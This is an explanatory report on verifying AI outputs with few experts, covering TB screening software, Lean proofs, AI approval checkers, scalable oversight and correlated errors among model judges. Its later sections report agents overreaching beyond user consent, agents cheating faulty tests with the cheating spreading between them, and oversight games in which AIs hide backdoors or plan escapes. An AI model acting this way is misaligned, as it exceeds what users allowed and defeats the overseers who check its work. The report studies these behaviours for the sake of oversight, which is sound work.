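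Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis gives each image a score. Health workers ask people who score above a threshold for a sputum sample, and a laboratory tests it for the bacterium. A healthy person flagged by the software therefore usually has one unnecessary test, not months of unnecessary treatment, so a radiologist doesn't have to confirm each reading.

The World Health Organization accepts this arrangement, although it generally recommends that clinicians review AI outputs. Since 2021, WHO has recommended that programmes screening people aged 15 and over may use such software "in place of human readers". The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations of three products. The evaluators set each product to find 90% of confirmed cases and compared its accuracy with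 human readers'. The ranges of accuracy for software and readers overlapped so much that WHO's experts saw little difference. They also noted that general practitioners read the X-rays in many clinics and may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations.

WHO had no data on how well the TB software detects other lung diseases, so a patient with lung cancer could get a reassuring score. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after a new evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still advised against using them for children under 15 and said that anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment.

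Some of the best evidence from understaffed clinics comes from three counties in China. In *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran AI software on old X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 county and township facilities. They compared its results with the radiologists' original reports and with a register of confirmed tuberculosis cases.

| | Radiologists | Software |
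|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 679 | 13,515 |
| Confirmed cases among them | 70 | 229 |
| Share of all 273 confirmed cases | 25.6% | 83.9% |
| Patients flagged per confirmed case | 10 | 59 |

The software flagged all 70 tuberculosis cases that the radiologists had found. If radiologists reviewed only the flagged X-rays, they would have 85.5% less to read. But if they judged those X-rays as they had the first time, they would dismiss 159 of the 229 cases, and the clinics would still find only 70. Laboratory tests on only the 4,618 patients who scored above 0.75 would have found 189 cases, at about 24 tests per case.

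The comparison is probably unfair to the radiologists. Jiang and colleagues counted a report as suspecting tuberculosis only if its conclusion named the disease, so a radiologist who wrote "infection" and ordered more tests would count as missing the case. The software may also have been more accurate than it appeared, because some of the people it flagged may have had tuberculosis that nobody confirmed.

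Programmes in Uganda and India have used the software on people as they came for screening. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reported that it flagged 18,377 of 168,568 people in Delhi's slums. Of the people flagged, 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed 877 cases, or one for every 19 tests. If tuberculosis was as common among the 1,511 who didn't complete the test, about 79 of them had it.

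#### Setting the threshold

Someone still has to choose the software score at which people get a test. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, studied 52,835 people screened in Uganda. They estimated that, at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software finds 79.1% of cases and correctly clears 94.8% of people without the disease. At a threshold of 0.1, the estimates are 89.9% and 83.6%.

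About 80 in every 10,000 people screened had tuberculosis, if the researchers' main assumption is right. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would then find about nine more of those 80, but would require about 1,100 more tests. A programme with few test cartridges might reasonably decide not to lower the threshold.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how staff in Manila adjusted the threshold during screening. They started at 25 out of 100, which matched the radiologists' referral rate of 35%, and later raised it to 28 and then 32. After the last change, referrals fell from 32.6% of people to under 25%, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. If the people screened were otherwise similar, the programme missed seven cases per 1,000 people to avoid about 80 tests. That is a much worse trade than refusing the extra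 tests in Uganda, where finding each additional case would take over 100 tests.

The laboratory checks only the people whom the software flags. In Uganda, nobody tested the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If 0.3% had it, the software would find only 74.5% of cases at the lower threshold, instead of 89.9%. Testing a random sample of low scorers could narrow the estimate, but it would take many tests. In a sample of 3,000, a programme would expect to find three cases if the rate were 0.1% and nine if it were 0.3%.

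Tests are also scarce in many places that lack radiologists. The second edition of WHO's guideline on diagnosis recommends a new class of tests that outlying clinics can run close to the patient, and tongue swabs for people who can't produce sputum. Better tests would make it easier to do without an expert reader. But most diagnoses that an AI adviser might suggest in a rural clinic can't be confirmed with a single cheap test.

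### Software tests and formal proofs

Programmers have long used automatic tests to check code. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a website whose author defined success as passing two public sets of tests. One sends requests to the server and checks the replies, and the other clicks through the pages in a real browser. Once written, such tests can check any number of AI-written versions with almost no further human time.

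A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, then 100 random tests have a 90% chance of missing the fault. A formal proof can cover every possible input. The programmer writes a precise statement, such as "this function never returns a dose above the maximum", and a proof that it is true. A program called a proof checker then verifies each logical step.

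Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming (Langley 2026, *We have proof automation now*). AI models can now write many of these proofs. Nobody has to like or even understand a proof that the checker accepts, because only the proof's existence matters once the statement is correct (Langley 2026).

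Mathematics has the same shortage of reviewers as medicine, since no researcher can personally verify every result their work depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how the proof checker Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Even at one day per manuscript, one expert working 220 days a year would need more than three years to read them all.

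OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

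### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena illustrates this with two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so the coded version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code as a meaningful statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

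A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly safe, because no proof of it will pass. The greater danger is a mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove, since the proof will pass and readers may believe it establishes something harder.

Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper doesn't cover the main result. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code and estimates that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily think the main result had been checked.

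Reading the statement usually takes an expert much less time than reading the proof, but not always. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. Someone checking the statement only has to read the definitions that determine what it means, but these take up about 5,600 lines and are specialised. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

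People also have to run the checker and trust it. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. In August 2026, Lean's developers responded to bugs in its kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs, by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with several programs. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels and a proof that it is logically consistent. That kernel can check Lean's whole main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

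Clinical advice is much harder to check with formal proofs, because nobody can write a formal statement of "the right treatment for this patient". A developer could prove that a dose calculator follows a published formula or never exceeds a limit, but the proof would not show that the formula suits a malnourished child or that someone entered the child's weight correctly.

### An AI that approves another AI's actions

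Many decisions can't be checked against a laboratory test or a formal statement. For example, whether a coding agent may delete a file depends on what the user wanted, and a model checking the agent has to judge that from the conversation. In a test with planted dangerous commands, Claude Code's checker blocked 89% of them, while people refused 13.6%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of the checker's March 2026 version and gives its error rates.

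Simple rules allow most actions without using the checker. The agent may always read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. The checker judges the remaining actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files outside the project.

Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive agent couldn't lead the checker to a bad decision. The checker also performed worse in Anthropic's tests when it received the additional text. But without that text, it lacks some relevant facts. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel a job, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it.

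The checker works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. Allowed actions go ahead, while for blocked ones the same model reasons step by step before deciding again. This saves computing time because most actions never reach the slower stage.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real cases where an agent overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

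| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions the filter caught. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the rates for real overreach apply. The fast filter alone would stop about nine of the ten and interrupt 849 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about eight and interrupt 40. About one blocked action in six would then be dangerous, compared with one in 92 for the filter alone. If a person had to examine every action the filter blocked, it would be hard for them to spot the additional dangerous one among so many false alarms.

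When Anthropic's system blocks an action, the agent gets the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually results in only one more attempt. The system pauses for user input only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

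Anthropic considers the checker much better for people who would otherwise turn approvals off, but possibly worse for anyone who reads every command carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the checker. The experiment with planted commands suggests that few people read every command carefully, but a person might manage it for a handful of important ones. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly recommends that automatic checks cover the many individual changes, while people make the final call on the much rarer decisions that alter a design or an agreement between parts of a system.

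OpenAI has built a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions. The agent carries out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. The other 720 go to the checker, which approves 713 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of those and asks the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have to answer all 720 requests.

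In OpenAI's tests, the checker refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure partly measures agreement with users who may have approved requests without checking them, so the checker could have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the checker does not guarantee security.

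### A model that reviews every code change

A code-review model comments on finished work and usually leaves the decision to a person, much as AI Consult does with clinical officers' notes, whereas an approval model decides whether an action may happen. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by December 2025, OpenAI was using a model to review every code change its staff proposed.

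The team deliberately gave up some catches to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. It wanted the model to comment only when the expected benefit was positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm, in lost time and trust, equivalent to 15 minutes of work. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If the problem would take only five minutes to fix later, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

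Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewing model's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. The model commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The model therefore seems somewhat less useful on AI-written code, but developers may also look less closely at comments on code they didn't write.

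These figures measure how often developers acted on the comments, not what share of bugs the reviewer caught. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer changes needed bug fixes later, which is better evidence of a benefit, but they give no numbers and had no comparison group.

Checking an AI reviewer's comments can require an expert. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), Maja Trębacz said that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that the model was right. She had also begun to see people treat a review with no comments as proof that code was safe. If that habit spreads, adding a model reviewer could reduce human review. The reviewer and the code generator also use the same underlying model, so they may share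 blind spots.

### Weak overseers of stronger systems

The checkers at Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly as capable as the agents they check. Scalable oversight researchers study the harder case, in which a person or weaker model supervises a more capable system.

#### Critiques

A model can critique an output so that the overseer can examine a specific objection instead of searching the whole output for mistakes. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT. Trębacz and colleagues drew on that work for their code reviewer but considered the earlier methods unsuitable for practical use. Their reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, and human evaluators found that this helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

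Critiques help a weak overseer most if finding a flaw is easier than producing the work. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by giving an AI code reviewer different amounts of computing to find problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. But when they gave it less computing, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also couldn't count any new problems the reviewer found.

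Critiques are therefore used daily in software development. The closest medical evidence in 2026 is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians did better when given information that included other models' ratings of the AI's advice. However, the physicians worked on written cases rather than patients.

#### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would not have found alone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave the debaters three rounds. When a question was about an article, the judge could not read the article and had to rely on the debaters' arguments.

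More capable judges chose the right answer more often on three of four question sets. On the fourth, made up of yes-or-no questions, a better judge made little difference. More capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose the wrong answer. These results suggest that improving the judge helps even if the debaters improve too.

The design assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some false answers may also be easier to argue for than the truth. The experiment used questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well debate would work for a clinic deciding whether to refer a patient.

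#### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict how often oversight succeeds as the gap between overseer and system grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". They then gave each model an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, for each role. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

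p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins one game in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In some games, extra general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini, and in others it helped the Houdini more.

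The table gives their estimates for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

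Debate looks best, but its 51.7% is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The 10% estimate for Backdoor Code seems to come from extending the fitted trend to stronger models than the researchers tested, because even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half of their games against the weakest Guards.

These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, where that helps. A trusted weak model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee an even stronger one. Each step is easier, but all of them have to succeed. Suppose the game favours Guards so much that one with a general rating 400 points lower is an even match for the Houdini. A single step across that gap then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. With three steps, the overall success rate falls to 56%.

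If the game gives Guards no such advantage, dividing the gap into smaller steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. A single step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time. More layers of review help only if the overseer has an advantage at each layer.

Engels and colleagues ran only single-step games and calculated the results for longer chains, assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. They also told the Houdinis to be deceptive, and a model trained to deceive may behave differently. In the Wargames, the Houdinis only describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out.

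The approval models that Anthropic and OpenAI now use are a test of AI oversight outside games, but mostly with agents that aren't trying to deceive their overseers. Anthropic tuned its checker to catch honest mistakes and overeager agents, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that OpenAI's is not a defence against an agent that strategically hides its intentions. Most AI errors in a clinic would also be honest ones, such as misreading an X-ray, so the low success rates in these games may understate how well AI oversight would work in medical review.

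## Whether a model checker shares the errors it should catch

A second model can catch an AI's errors only if it does not make them too. Even models from different companies may share errors, because they learn from much of the same text.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss m² of them, so two checkers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. If the misses have correlation r, where 0 means independent and 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors, the share is:

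missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

| Correlation (r) | Errors both miss, if each misses 10% | Of 100 errors the first misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of extra errors that the second checker catches. Whether using several model checkers is worthwhile depends on how high the correlation is in practice.

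### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% from guessing.

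Random guessing is a weak baseline because exam writers choose wrong answers that look plausible, so two people who failed the same question would also agree more often than chance. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for models having the same developer. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13 points higher.

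Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. A judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their score is 0.5. (When the models are equally accurate, this score is the same as r in the formula above.) The researchers' own measure also counts two different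 wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

In a second experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. These are correlations on exam questions, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making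 a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

#### Follow-ups in 2026

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

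It gives 2.2 for nine judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. On three sets of sentences, the full panel was never meaningfully better than its best member. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones look no more independent. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers with 91–93% accuracy. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own models.

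Part of that 0.56 may come from mistakes in the answer key, because a wrong label makes every good judge appear to err on the same question. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges who scored 92% would still show a correlation of about 0.4. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels would have little effect on it.

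*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises a similar doubt. It found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that people follow unstated marking conventions, while both kinds of judge apply the rubric too literally.

Some evidence suggests that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of longer tasks. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. GPT-5.4 tended to invent requirements in the coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. If "overlap" means the errors two models both made as a share of all the errors either made, independent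 checkers would overlap by about 5% if each was wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each was wrong 30% of the time. The result could therefore mean moderate correlation or almost none, depending on how often the models erred.

The correlation between the two models' errors probably varies with the task, and a clinic can't look it up. It is unlikely to be zero, and using a checker from a different brand doesn't guarantee that it is low.

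A weaker model can be a more independent second checker. In Hossain's data, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When two checkers have different error rates, the formula for how often both are wrong becomes m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). Two frontier judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong in 4.8% of cases. Replacing one of them with an open-weight judge that is wrong 34% of the time lowers this to 3.6%. But the mixed pair disagrees in about 35% of cases, compared with 6% for the frontier pair, and somebody has to settle those disagreements, which makes the replacement a bad choice where experts are scarce.

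### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model that checks its own work is the most extreme case of a correlated checker. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the models made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding their names is not much of a remedy. Answers twice as long also ranked about 1.3 places better.

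Models also favour their own answers when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, though that ratio comes from few errors, because it judged 97% of the tests correctly. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias in the instruction-following test but did not remove it.

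Models may pass their own wrong answers simply because a model that gets a question wrong usually doesn't know the answer. It may accept someone else's wrong answer just as easily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that on a task with no writing style to recognise, self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the author. Adding labels alone raised scores for work marked as the judge's own and lowered them for work marked as someone else's.

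In a clinic, a wrong dose that the checker misses is equally dangerous whether the checker is biased or lacks the knowledge to catch the error. Using another company's model should help with bias, but it helps with missing knowledge only if the other model has that knowledge.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also come to share errors after deployment by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Only code written to trick the test could pass it, and the instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

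When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents open a record of their teammates' submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Most of these runs used one OpenAI model, but several other models behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

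Adding a good checker did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. The rejected code still showed them a method that worked on the test. A reviewer this good would let few cheats through, but if a checker missed 10% of cheats, a rise in the share of agents cheating from 7% to 34% would raise the share whose cheats got through from 0.7% to 3.4%.

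Warnings worked better than rejection in some of the experiments. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent's warning and to two after two warnings. Warnings were much weaker once the record showed a cheat as accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation: 70% did, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

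Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a clinic. The mechanism could still operate wherever an AI adviser reads earlier AI-written notes that a busy clinician approved. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that recent frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

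### Whether a person would do better

People share errors too. Most of the physicians who read AI-drafted messages missed the same errors, and majority votes didn't help the students who classified blood cells. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences as the models would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of a hundred people had chosen.

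An independent reviewer adds little if they catch few errors. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the model checker's works out to about 0.09, so the testers were an almost independent second check, but they missed 86% of the commands.

Suppose a first checker misses 10% of errors. Adding a second model that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' misses, would leave 5.5% of errors uncaught. A person whose misses were independent of the first checker's would have to catch 45% of errors to do as well. Such a person would leave 6.7% if they caught a third of errors, like the physicians reading drafts, and 8.6% if they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. A correlated model can be the better second check, unless the human reviewer has facts that the model lacks, as a clinical officer who examines the patient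 does.

### How model graders compare with physicians

Finding out whether a model checker is good enough for medical work requires comparing its verdicts with physicians'. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports such comparisons as balanced F1 scores, which give equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria it fails. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. On 52 cases in English, model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other. In Japanese, two physicians scored 0.756 against each other on 911 criteria.

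The English graders came fairly close to the level of agreement between physicians, but that level is modest. Agreement between the two Japanese physicians was only about halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of 0.51). Many criteria in such tests concern completeness or tone, so a grader could do well on them while missing dangerous advice.

Studies that insert errors are closer to what a clinic needs. Pan and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had a model insert errors into medical answers, then compared the verdicts of three strong graders from different families. Graders could record a win, tie or loss for each pair of answers. All three agreed on only 37.6% of pairs, and each gave a different verdict on 8.8%, so at least one grader was wrong on nearly two-thirds of pairs. This is a bad sign for their accuracy, but it also means they can't be making all the same mistakes.

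None of these studies covers rural patients or a language with little written material online. Ansari and colleagues took their questions from American physicians and had not finished the physician review of the judges' rankings. Japanese is well represented in models' training data. In the Rwandan comparison described earlier, models answered questions only slightly less well in Kinyarwanda than in English. A checker has to detect errors in fluent Kinyarwanda answers, and that ability could fall more sharply.

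### The expert hours needed to validate a checker

A clinic that wants to rely on a model checker needs to know what share of errors the checker misses. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because if 1% of outputs are wrong, a checker that approves everything is still 99% accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts wrong outputs.

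Measuring whether a model checker shares the errors it should catch requires a collection of real errors, which only experts can identify. At an error rate of 1%, experts would have to check 10,000 cases to find 100 errors. At ten minutes per case, that is about 1,667 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one physician. If the checker missed 10 of those 100 errors, its true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

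Experts can't save much time by reading only what the checker flags if they need to find every error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs contain errors, and the checker flags 90 of those and 4% of the correct outputs. Experts could read the 486 flagged outputs in 81 hours. To find the other ten errors, they would also have to read the 9,514 outputs the checker approved, which would take another 1,586 hours.

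The checker can also share blind spots with the experts who measure it, which makes it look better than it is. Suppose the experts find 67 of the 100 errors, and the checker misses 20, including 15 of the 33 that the experts missed. The clinic would count 5 misses in 67 and report a miss rate of 7%, when the real rate is 20%.

Using a better model to do the measuring doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to measure that model. *Pramana* (2026) calls this a "measurement regress". Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues about a related task, using a model judge to help estimate a model's score. It shows that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. If the same limit applied here, a clinic would still need over 800 hours.

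#### Planted errors

An expert can instead insert 100 known mistakes into correct outputs, at ten minutes each. This takes about 17 hours, a hundredth of the time needed to collect real mistakes. The clinic can also use the inserted mistakes to test its human reviewers.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. An expert plants mistakes that experts think of, such as a tenfold overdose, whereas the AI's own mistakes are ones that a model found plausible. Anthropic's checker missed a much smaller share of artificial data leaks than of real overreaching actions, although the two were also different kinds of misbehaviour. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, which also suggests that models respond differently to artificial examples. Asking a model to write the planted errors would save even more time,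 but the model might leave out mistakes that models don't recognise.

#### Shared test sets

Fifty clinics that used the same AI could split the 1,667 hours, at about 33 hours each. They would collect real errors, including rare ones that a single clinic might not see for years.

However, a pooled set represents the average clinic, so it would contain few errors that depend on one clinic's abbreviations, drug supply or language. A large urban hospital would probably contribute more cases than a remote clinic. The set also goes out of date, because a new version of the AI makes different mistakes. If the cases became public, developers might train on them, and the checker's score would then be a poor guide to its performance on new cases. Each clinic could use some of its review hours to build its own set, which would be too small to measure the miss rate precisely but might reveal an obvious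 local failure.

#### Several model families

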